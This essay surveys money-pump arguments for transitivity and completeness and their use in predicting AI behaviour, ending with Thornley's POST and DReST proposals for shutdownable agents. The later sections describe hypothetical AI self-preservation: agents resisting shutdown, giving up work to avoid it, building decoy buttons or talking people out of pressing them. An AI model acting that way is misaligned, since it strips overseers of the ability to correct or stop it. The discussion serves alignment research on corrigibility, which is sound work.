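The pump works against cycles of any length. But preferences can be intransitive without forming a cycle, as the example of the drinker with a thousand cups of coffee showed. Three cups are enough to show this. Suppose a coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't notice one extra lump of sugar, but prefers three lumps to one. The drinker is then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but not between one and three.

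The dealer can't exploit her with the same offers. Suppose she has the cup with three lumps, and the dealer offers to let her pay to keep it, then to swap it for one lump, then to swap it for two. She doesn't mind whether she ends up with two lumps or three, and neither is worse than one, so she refuses the cup with one lump. So she has no reason to pay at the start.

Gustafsson gives two ways to close the gap. One is to add small prices, which turn her indifference into preference. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a penny and three cost two pence. She prefers three lumps to one, because the difference in taste is worth paying two pence for. But she prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because in each case she can't taste the difference and the smaller number is cheaper. Her preferences now form a cycle, so the dealer can use the money pump on her.

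This assumes that a penny is enough to turn indifference into a preference, which is a special case of transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity may doubt this too. Frank Restle's example was a person who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar, though she would rather have the Boston trip free. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists despite a small difference in price behaves like a preferential gap, and that a separate money pump, designed for agents with such gaps, then applies.

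His other method uses gambles, and doesn't assume that small prices break ties. Let a die decide which cup the coffee drinker gets:

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, X gives her three lumps and Y gives her one, so X is better. Otherwise the two cups differ by a single lump and she is indifferent. X is never worse than Y and is sometimes better, so it seems she should prefer X. By the same reasoning she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which gives the dealer a cycle to exploit.

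She might answer that all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup, so she has no reason to prefer any of them. But if the three columns had different probabilities, she couldn't say this, and the argument would still work. She would then have to reject the principle that she should prefer a gamble which is never worse and might be better.

Neither method works when transitivity fails because the agent doesn't rank two of the options against each other. To rule out those failures, Gustafsson must first show that rational preferences are complete. Without completeness, he can still show that if A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and so on down to some last option, the agent must not strictly prefer the last option to A.

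### Refusing, and sticking to a plan

The agent could refuse every offer from the dealer, but it expects to accept C when the time comes, so it can't count on its own refusal. Arif Ahmed defends a rule that he thinks solves this problem. Under the rule, the agent avoids, if it can, any choice that may lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from the full set of options. It would never pick A minus one unit when it could have A, so it refuses to pay.

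Gustafsson answers that his argument still shows that refusing is irrational, whatever rule the agent follows. Ahmed replies that such an agent avoids exploitation even if it is irrational. That would be a strange defence of the agent's rationality, but it matters for predicting whether a real agent will lose money.

Gustafsson also describes a money pump that works against an agent following this rule. Suppose the agent owns a ticket with an equal chance of winning A, B or C, and would pay two units to swap whichever prize it won for the one it preferred. These swaps only change which result of the draw leads to which prize. Before the draw, the agent can see that it will end up with the same chance of each prize and two units less, so it will pay the dealer one unit not to offer the swap.

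Another response is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed. The agent decides at the start to keep A, and when the dealer offers C, the agent turns it down even though it prefers C to A. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, so it is irrational to act against them. The plan may have been a good idea at the start, when the alternative was to pay, but once the dealer offers C, the agent can get something it prefers to A.

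A defender might say that a resolute agent doesn't act against its preferences, because it has come to prefer A to everything else. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, since the agent has escaped by giving up its cyclic preferences. Or the agent might keep the cycle but also care about following through on its decisions, so that it prefers A with the plan intact to C with the plan broken. Gustafsson denies that it is rational to care about this for its own sake, because the decision is in the past and the agent can no longer do anything about it.

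Mark Machina's best-known example seems to show that the past can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose who gets it. When the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although before the toss she didn't mind which child got it. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that fairness is part of the outcome. That seems right, but he then has to explain why an agent may rationally care how fairly a child got a treat but not whether the agent kept to its own plan. He acknowledges that his theory restricts what an agent can rationally want, while a purely formal theory would not.

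This dispute matters less for a machine than for a person, because a programmer can write an agent that carries out its plan whatever it later comes to prefer. In the simple pump, the agent would keep A and all its money, whether or not Gustafsson would call it rational.

### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Other critics accept that the agent would pay but deny that this shows anything wrong with its preferences. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences might also have good effects. Gustafsson answers that knowingly paying for something the agent could have had for free shows irrationality, whether or not the preferences are useful.

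Brian Hedden compared the agent to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't call either player irrational for this, so perhaps we shouldn't blame the agent if its earlier and later selves fail to cooperate. But the players fail to cooperate because they want different things. Gustafsson observes that the agent's earlier and later selves have exactly the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they don't have that excuse.

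Another kind of money pump does without a series of trades and aims to show the flaw in cyclic preferences at a single moment. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this doesn't help, because an agent can avoid exploitation by this kind of pump too without getting rid of the supposed irrationality.

Experiments suggest that people don't let others exploit their cyclic preferences for money indefinitely. Gustafsson welcomes this finding, because people who change their preferences after losing money seem to have learned the lesson of his argument.

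### Temkin and the long life with mosquito bites

Some philosophers have defended cyclic preferences on the grounds that the options themselves form a cycle. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) described asking thousands of people two questions. Would it be better to suffer a pain of some intensity, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long? And would it be better to have one extra mosquito bite every month of a very long life that already had fifteen a month, or to have two years of excruciating torture that you wouldn't remember and that left no lasting damage? He estimated that over 95% preferred the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second.

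Most people's judgments about pain conflict with transitivity. They say that two years of torture would be worse if the pain were a little milder but lasted twice as long. The same change can be repeated until the pain is no stronger than one extra mosquito bite a month. After twenty steps, the two years have become about two million. If each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the two years of torture are better than the bites, and almost nobody believes that.

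Temkin once concluded that "better than" isn't transitive, but he now considers that too strong. People's two answers and transitivity can't all be right, but each is so plausible that he doesn't know which to give up. He doesn't think giving up transitivity would be easy. A buyer choosing among seven cars can compare two at a time and discard the loser, which takes only six comparisons. But if "better than" can form a cycle, the first car she discarded might be better than the one she finally buys.

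He also suggests how transitivity could fail. On what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with. One more bite a month may be trivial next to torture but matter a great deal next to a slightly stronger pain that ends sooner.

Gustafsson doesn't discuss Temkin's argument in his book, but his pump applies to anyone whose preferences follow these answers. Suppose such a person is due to have the life with the extra bites, and the dealer offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer to replace the extra bites with torture, then with the slightly milder and longer pain, and so on down the spectrum. She would accept the last of these offers, because she prefers a slightly stronger and shorter pain to the bites. She also prefers each pain to the one after it, so if she reasons backwards from the last offer,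 she can see that she would accept the torture as soon as he offered it, and she pays the fee to avoid that.

A defender of the comparative view may reply that the bites are not the same option throughout, since they are worse when the alternative is a short pain than when it is torture. Gustafsson responds to a similar case, in which a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home makes him a coward only if he could have gone mountaineering. Gustafsson allows the man to care about cowardice but not merely about having had a different alternative. The defender would therefore have to name something about the life with bites that changes with the alternative, as cowardice does. It is hard to see what that could be, because the bites itch just as much either way. But defenders may reject this demand, because the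 comparative view holds that the comparison itself can change how bad the bites are.

Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it shows only that a person shouldn't have all these preferences at once, not which of them she should change. Nor does it prove that betterness is transitive, since she might decide that betterness is cyclic but keep her own preferences transitive to avoid being exploited.

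### Will capable AI agents stop being exploitable?

Writers on AI have used money pumps to predict that a highly capable agent will come to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, because it will avoid giving up things it values for nothing in return. On this view, we can therefore treat the agent as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traced the idea to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with developing it from 2015. Early versions often supposed that an AI would rewrite its own code to remove exploitable preferences. Bales considered a broader version, in which developers, market competition and AI systems that help train other AI systems all favour competent agents, and competent agents aren't exploitable. He argued that the prediction fails at three points.

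He first points out that no money pump supports all four axioms, and he stresses the lack of support for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and still pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, or one as small as you like. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so this isn't a sure loss, though it may seem excessive. Elliott Thornley also denies that a money pump can establish completeness for AI agents.

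Bales then asks whether capable agents would avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Presumably the cycles do them little harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it. An AI agent loses money only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and can supply the things it wants to trade for. A swindler who meets these conditions may find it easier to lie to the agent, and having transitive preferences would not protect it from that.

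Removing every inconsistency takes effort that could instead make the agent better at something else, and checking a vast number of possible choices against the axioms may take more computation than any machine can do. An AI with cyclic preferences also might not want its successor's preferences to be transitive. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider paying for a worse outcome.

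Gustafsson claims only that cyclic preferences are irrational, so he can ignore how often anyone will meet the dealer. We can't use his argument to predict what training or competition will do to an AI agent unless we also estimate how often the agent will meet the dealer and how much it will lose.

Bales's remaining objection is that the prediction would be uninformative even if it were true. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It may be a victim of the pump, or it may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, and thought each worth a penny. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) credits Rohin Shah with the general point that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks exactly that history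 above all others. Even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches therefore maximises some utility function.

This objection is correct as long as we say nothing about what the agent wants. If we know that the agent cares only about fruit and money, and doesn't care when it has each fruit, then it has lost three pennies, and no utility function that fits those wants makes its swaps sensible. Bales similarly concludes that the prediction becomes informative only when we add substantive claims about an AI's goals. The prediction may then rest mostly on those claims.

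Bales thinks a weaker prediction still holds, that pressure to be competent will push AI agents towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, most strongly in situations they often meet and where others could take advantage of them. AI Impacts also expects some pressure of this kind to make agents pursue their goals more forcefully. An agent that works for something one day and against it the next wastes effort, like a company whose successive chief executives keep undoing one another's policies. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes as worth fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an entirely new goal.

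But the pressure to become consistent may be very weak. AI Impacts says an agent would correct itself only if it noticed the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, saw the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its own preferences. Its developers could correct it instead. They would probably do so to bring its preferences closer to their own, and it would then become only as consistent as they were.

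## The trader who cannot rank two options

A dealer can profit from a cyclic agent because it prefers each new item to the last. Now consider an agent with no cycles that can't rank everything. It owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar (A), which it prefers to the egg alone (A-minus). It doesn't rank either of these against a long-lost wedding album (B), not even as a tie. The dealer makes two offers:

1. Swap A for B.
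2. If the agent accepts, swap B for A-minus.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both. If it does, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar, when it could have kept both. It knew about the two offers from the start. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it in his case for completeness.

The pump works only if the agent has a preferential gap between A and B. If the agent were indifferent between them, it would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap.

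But this pump is weaker than the one for cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers to accept each offer, whereas this agent could accept or refuse either offer without acting against any of its preferences.

### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists doubted completeness long before anyone applied it to AI. Robert Aumann, a founder of modern game theory, called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought all the axioms described real life inaccurately, but he found this one "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*).

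One utility function can't represent a gap, but a set of them can. The rule is that one option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. Two functions are enough for the agent with the egg:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A (egg and dollar) | 3 | 2 |
| A-minus (egg) | 2 | 1 |
| B (album) | 1 | 3 |

Both functions score A above A-minus, so the agent prefers A to A-minus. Their rankings of B against A differ, as do their rankings of B against A-minus, so the agent has a gap between B and each of the other two options. The agent would be indifferent between two options only if each function scored them equally.

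Averaging the two columns would rank all three options, with scores of 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for A-minus. But nothing in the agent's preferences determines how much weight each column should get.

The same idea works when the agent is unsure what will happen. Frank Anscombe and Aumann had derived one probability distribution and one utility function from an agent's preferences among bets on horse races, whose odds are unknown, and roulette wheels, whose odds are known. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau removed completeness from their axioms and got a convex set of expected utilities, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

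In some members of Nau's set, the value of a prize may depend on which horse wins. Nau had to strengthen another axiom to get a set made up only of ordinary pairs of probabilities and utilities, in which a prize has the same value whichever horse wins. Duarte met a similar difficulty with bets that pay out in quantum measurements. The agent's overall preferences may treat every state of the world alike even though some of the functions behind them do not, so Duarte required each function to treat every state alike.

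### What the cited theorems prove

Writers who predict that capable AI agents will maximise expected utility often cite theorems as well as money pumps. These theorems supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

Elliott Thornley denied that the preferences of AI agents must be consistent and transitive. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reviews the results that people usually cite for this claim and finds that none proves it.

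| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximise expected utility | They don't show that an agent loses anything by violating the axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
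| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't concern preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Some readers thought Thornley's title was too strong. One replied with a short theorem showing that an agent's preferences can't form a cycle if it has a price for every swap and no series of swaps returns it to where it started at a loss. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent without cycles can still have gaps, meaning pairs of options it cannot rank.

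After that, the two largely agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they describe a theorem in words. Either way, a theorem that assumes preferences are complete gives no reason to expect that they will be.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they lose their support if his pump for completeness fails. He doesn't present the pumps as theorems.

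### How the policy blocks the pump

Thornley's agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Suppose it swaps A for B. It has now turned down A, which it prefers to A-minus, so it refuses to swap the album (B) for the egg alone (A-minus). It had no preference between those two, so it gives up nothing by refusing. If it refuses the first swap, it keeps A. Either way, it never ends up with A-minus.

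One might worry that the policy would sometimes force the agent to choose against its preferences. Suppose it has turned down some option X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy causes trouble only if it rules out Y while the agent prefers Y to Z. Thornley showed that this can't happen to an agent that looks ahead:

1. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y.
2. The agent also prefers Y to Z, so if its strict preferences are transitive, it prefers X to Z.
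3. Turning down X could therefore lead only to something worse than X.
4. The agent could see this when it still had the chance to take X, so it would have taken X and would never have faced the choice between Y and Z.

The same reasoning applies to longer series of offers. It depends on the agent having transitive strict preferences, knowing which offers are coming, and being able to reason backwards from the last one. Thornley considered it fair to assume the knowledge and the reasoning ability, because an agent that lacks them may lose money even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. Under his policy, the agent never has to pass up something it prefers, as it sometimes would under resolute choice.

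The assumption about transitivity is less secure. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot rank A against C. If it starts by choosing C, it will later pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Looking ahead, it sees that choosing C would leave it with A minus two pence, so it chooses A at once. It would even pay a penny for A at the start. But if nobody were going to offer the later swaps, it might choose C over a free A. The agent is therefore paying to avoid having extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

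### The cost of remembering

The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its past. Two agents with the same preferences might both be choosing between the album and the egg without the dollar. If one of them earlier turned down the egg with the dollar, it must keep the album, while the other may take either. This conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that only the options still available matter, but a programmer can easily give an agent a record of what it has turned down.

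The record may be short. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it can delete any entry it likes less than another entry, since the better one already rules out everything the worse one would. In the egg example, the agent needs to remember one item. An agent with many gaps may need a long record, however, and an agent that maximises a single utility function doesn't need one.

Thornley had dropped one assumption about preferences but had to add several about foresight and about sticking to a policy, and one critic took this as a hint that complete preferences are the natural result. The critic also thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences was almost the same as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed with both points, but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently. The critic's first point bears on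 which agents are easiest to build or train, where simplicity may matter a good deal.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem is the most promising of the cited results, because it does concern dominated strategies. It applies to policies for acting on what one observes. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a chance above zero.

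The proof represents each policy as a point, with one coordinate for how good its result would be in each circumstance. If no available policy dominates the chosen one, a flat surface fits between the available points and the region where a dominating policy would lie. The tilt of that surface gives the probabilities. As Thornley pointed out, an agent with gaps has no single number for how good each result is, so the proof can't represent its policies as points.

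One critic used a money pump to argue that an agent's preferences must be complete. The critic claimed that when an agent has no preference between two goods, it will accept a swap in either direction, so a dealer can choose whichever direction helps to exploit it. But an agent with no preference between two goods doesn't have to accept every trade between them, and Thornley's agent refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has turned down.

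The critic then compared the agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit either, because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. The agent with the egg, by contrast, prefers having the dollar and acts on that preference whenever it can.

### Does the agent act as if its preferences were complete?

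If the agent keeps A, it has done what its first utility function recommends, and if it swaps A for B and stops, it has done what its second recommends. An observer who sees one series of trades could therefore describe the agent as having picked one of its utility functions at random at the start and maximised it. Someone put this to Thornley as a conjecture, and he thought it sounded right.

In 2019, John Wentworth defended an agent that would trade neither mushroom pizza for anchovy nor anchovy for mushroom. Nate Soares later persuaded him that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Suppose the agent has mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. If it refuses any swap that one of its utility functions opposes, it turns down the anchovy and never gets the pepperoni. It would do better to commit in advance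 to accept some of these trades, perhaps at random. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such commitments tend to complete the agent's preferences.

Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents* that the veto causes the problem, because the agent judges each swap without looking ahead. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent considers everything it could still get, rules out any result if it strictly prefers another, and picks freely among the rest. Because the agent can still get pepperoni, the rule excludes mushroom, so the agent accepts the anchovy and then either keeps it or swaps it for pepperoni.

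Wentworth replied that real agents don't know which offers are coming. Thornley extended the rule by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose pepperoni has an even chance of being offered, and the agent would accept it. Taking the anchovy now is then a lottery with an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. If the agent ranks this lottery against mushroom, it takes whichever it prefers. If it has a gap between them, neither choice is dominated. The rule works only if the agent has some idea of what might be offered, and Thornley has acknowledged becoming less sure that we should assume advance knowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do.

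The agent might also be short-sighted while the process that trains it is not. Thornley accepted that training could then fill in the agent's gaps, but showed that it wouldn't always help. Suppose half of the agent's choices between A and B are followed by the offer of an improved A if it picks B, and the other half by the offer of an improved B if it picks A. If the agent picks A with probability p, the chance that it misses an improvement on what it picked is

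0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so training can't reduce the loss by making the agent prefer A or B. If the first kind of case makes up 60% of the total, always picking B cuts the chance of a miss to 40%. Training may therefore push towards complete preferences when some opportunities are more common than others. That is a claim about training, however, and the coherence argument was supposed to show that capable agents would complete their own preferences.

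Thornley thought it a more serious problem that an agent has little reason to keep its gaps. An agent that prefers A to B will usually resist having that preference reversed, because it would then make choices that it now thinks are worse. If it has a gap between A and B, coming to prefer A won't make it choose anything it now ranks below B. Tim L. Williamson has argued that filling the gap could still lead to bad choices among other options. Thornley wasn't convinced by the short version of that argument and described the problem as a serious limitation.

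### Petersen's proofs

Sami Petersen turned the defence into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. His agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of them. The earlier comparison only helps the agent choose among plans that are already acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against a preference.

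Petersen doesn't assume that preferences are transitive. He requires only that no chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads back to its starting point if one of the steps is a strict preference. This is exactly the condition under which someone could fill in all the agent's gaps and get a complete and transitive order. He proved the following:

- When outcomes are certain, even an agent that never looks ahead can't be forced by its preferences into a sure loss.
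- An agent that uses the tie-breaking rule and looks ahead is invulnerable, including when chance events affect the outcome.
- If it reasons backwards from the end, this holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as in a game against someone who predicts its choices.

An agent that reasons backwards needs the tie-breaking rule. Petersen found that without the rule, such an agent could still make a dominated choice.

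He also considered whether repeated choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences, a process he called trammelling. Suppose a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water, and it could have set off towards the water instead.

An unexpected offer can restrict the agent's choices. Suppose the agent with the egg chooses the album over A without knowing that anyone will later offer the egg alone. When that offer comes, the agent must keep the album under the policy, as if it strictly preferred the album, although it has a gap between the two. Petersen proved that the policy can't restrict every choice in this way. If the agent can rank options within certain groups but never across them, at least one option from each group stays open. Here the two versions of the egg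 form one group and the album forms the other, so the agent can always choose freely between A and B.

The assumption about groups is strong. Most people who can't choose between an egg and an album would take the egg if it came with a million dollars. That one comparison connects the two groups, so this part of the proof no longer applies. A weaker result still holds, which is that if the agent can't rank any two of the available options, and prefers nothing else to any of them, it remains free to choose among them.

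Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away, because if the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, all the trammelling has happened at the first step. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent choosing among A, B and an improved A may pick B once and the improved A the next time.

The two were partly asking different questions. Someone who wants to predict the rest of one series of trades can often treat the agent as having complete preferences. But that description fails across many fresh starts, or when a small improvement to A doesn't stop the agent from sometimes choosing B. Which question matters depends on what purpose the gaps in the agent's preferences are meant to serve.

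### Would such an agent be useful?

Even if these proofs are correct, they don't show that anyone would want an agent with incomplete preferences. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* urged Thornley to describe a sensible situation in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has such preferences. Another critic asked for a concrete example. Thornley told him to imagine an agent, as powerful as the critic liked, that ranks A above A-minus but doesn't rank B against either, though he expected this wouldn't satisfy the critic. His answer shows that such an agent is possible, but not that it would do any job well.

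Someone else in the debate suggested an agent that collects apples and bananas. It prefers one basket to another only if the basket has more of one fruit and no less of the other. Such an agent can still take good deals. It might refuse to swap an apple for a banana but agree to swap it for a banana and $10,000.

A program that shops for two people could work this way, making only the trades that neither of them would mind. But it would have to judge its trades together. If it judged them one at a time, it would refuse a trade that left one person slightly worse off and the other much better off, even if the next trade would have made up for the first person's loss. A program that weighed both people's interests in a single utility function would make both trades.

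Gaps might also save effort, since a system that lacks the resources to compare every pair of options may do well enough without ranking them all. Thornley wants gaps for safety reasons, because he hopes that an agent with the right ones will let people switch it off.

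## Agents designed with incomplete preferences so that they accept shutdown

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off on the way because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Most utility functions create the same incentive, because an agent usually achieves more if it keeps running. A function that gives a higher number to being off than to staying on gives the agent an incentive to bring about its own shutdown. To remove both incentives, the function would have to give the two outcomes exactly equal numbers in every situation the agent meets.

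Thornley (2024) made this difficulty precise in *The shutdown problem*. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents with ordinary preferences won't behave this way, then looked for an assumption to give up.

### What the theorems assume

In the basic case, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to make them press it.

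A useful agent will rarely be indifferent between being shut down early and being shut down late, although such indifference might seem safe. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long one, and discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It prefers a short run with four facts to one with three, so by transitivity it also prefers the short run with four to the long run with two. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

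Such an agent may also make sacrifices to avoid shutdown. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down tomorrow or stays on and discovers nothing. Then it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent tomorrow's shutdown and discover 101 facts. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

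These results rest on the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | All three results |
| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | The agent has a preference about shutdown, and will pay for it |
| Option set independence | A preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | All three results |
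| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | The agent acts on its preference |
| Better chances | The agent prefers one result to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of that result | The agent acts on its preference |
| Indifference to shifted chances | Moving probability between results that tie makes no difference | The agent acts on its preference |
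| Indifference to manipulation | The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button | The agent acts on its preference |
| Pareto indifference | Two histories tie if they match in achievement at every step and in when someone presses the button | The agent will pay |
| Patience | The agent will sometimes give up a little now for more later | The agent will pay |

Transitivity and completeness are the two assumptions about the order of the agent's preferences. Option set independence keeps that order the same whichever options are available. Completeness matters because it turns every lack of preference into a tie, so any small improvement to one option can make the agent prefer it. The agent can act on a preference about the shutdown button without having complete preferences.

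Completeness looks like the best assumption to drop, since most of the others are hard to give up. An agent that didn't think even one step ahead would be useless, and so would one with no patience. Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button looks more promising, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident it had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Or its aversion might be too weak to stop it when it had an unusually good opportunity.

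### Ranking only histories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a complete history of the agent's situations and actions up to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

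The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four if both runs were short or both were long. But it would have no preference between a short run with no facts and a long run with five. People's preferences rarely have gaps this wide, since a large enough improvement to one option, such as adding a million dollars to the egg, usually makes them prefer it. The POST agent only ranks options within the same group, so no improvement would make it prefer a run of one length to a run of another. Petersen needed this pattern for his proof that some choices always stay open.

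Thornley defines these preferences by behavior. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A over B, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Defining preferences by choice usually makes them complete, but Thornley's definition allows gaps because it considers how the agent would choose over many repetitions. The agent has a gap between two options if it chooses between them at random and would still do so after one of them improved.

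One objection to this definition is that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Resisting shutdown makes a long run more likely, but neither resisting nor allowing it rules out any length. The agent is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and POST allows it to prefer one to the other.

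Take an agent that cares only about making paperclips, and can run for one step or two:

| Choice | Stops after one step | Stops after two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown takes up the agent's first step, so it makes one fewer paperclip. An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips accepts this loss for a better chance of a second step. A POST agent compares the choices separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it stops early, and 3 instead of 2 if it stops late, so it allows shutdown.

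This step also needs the principle that an agent with no preference between several results won't pay to change their probabilities. If an ice cream shop spun a wheel to choose your free flavor, and you had no preference among the flavors on it, you wouldn't give the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents to behave the same way. If an agent that fetches coffee bribes the barista to hand over the left of two identical cups, it wastes its user's money, so its developers will train it to stop.

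The argument covers only cases where resisting makes the agent worse off in some way, since otherwise the agent has no reason not to resist. In many real choices, an option is also better at one length and worse at another, so comparing options one length at a time doesn't settle which to choose. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for these cases. The agent adds up how good an option would be at each length, without weighting the lengths by how likely the option makes them. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

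This rule gives the agent a number for every option it will face in the real world, where it can never fix its own lifespan for certain. Thornley therefore says that POST agents have complete preferences once deployed. The gaps are in choices between definite lifespans, which the agent faces only in training. The design leaves preferences incomplete there in order to produce a particular complete ordering in deployment.

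### Paying an agent to vary its lifespan

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to remove random choice. When an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. To train a POST agent, designers therefore need a reward that makes choosing randomly the best policy. They use one called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories").

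The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. Each time it collects a coin, it gets

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The agent is on its ith run, it has chosen this length a times before, k lengths are available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run twice. If it collects everything on its third run, it earns 0.9 for choosing the short run again or about 1.11 for choosing the long one. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so its best option is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

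The designers score the results with two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

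Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l).

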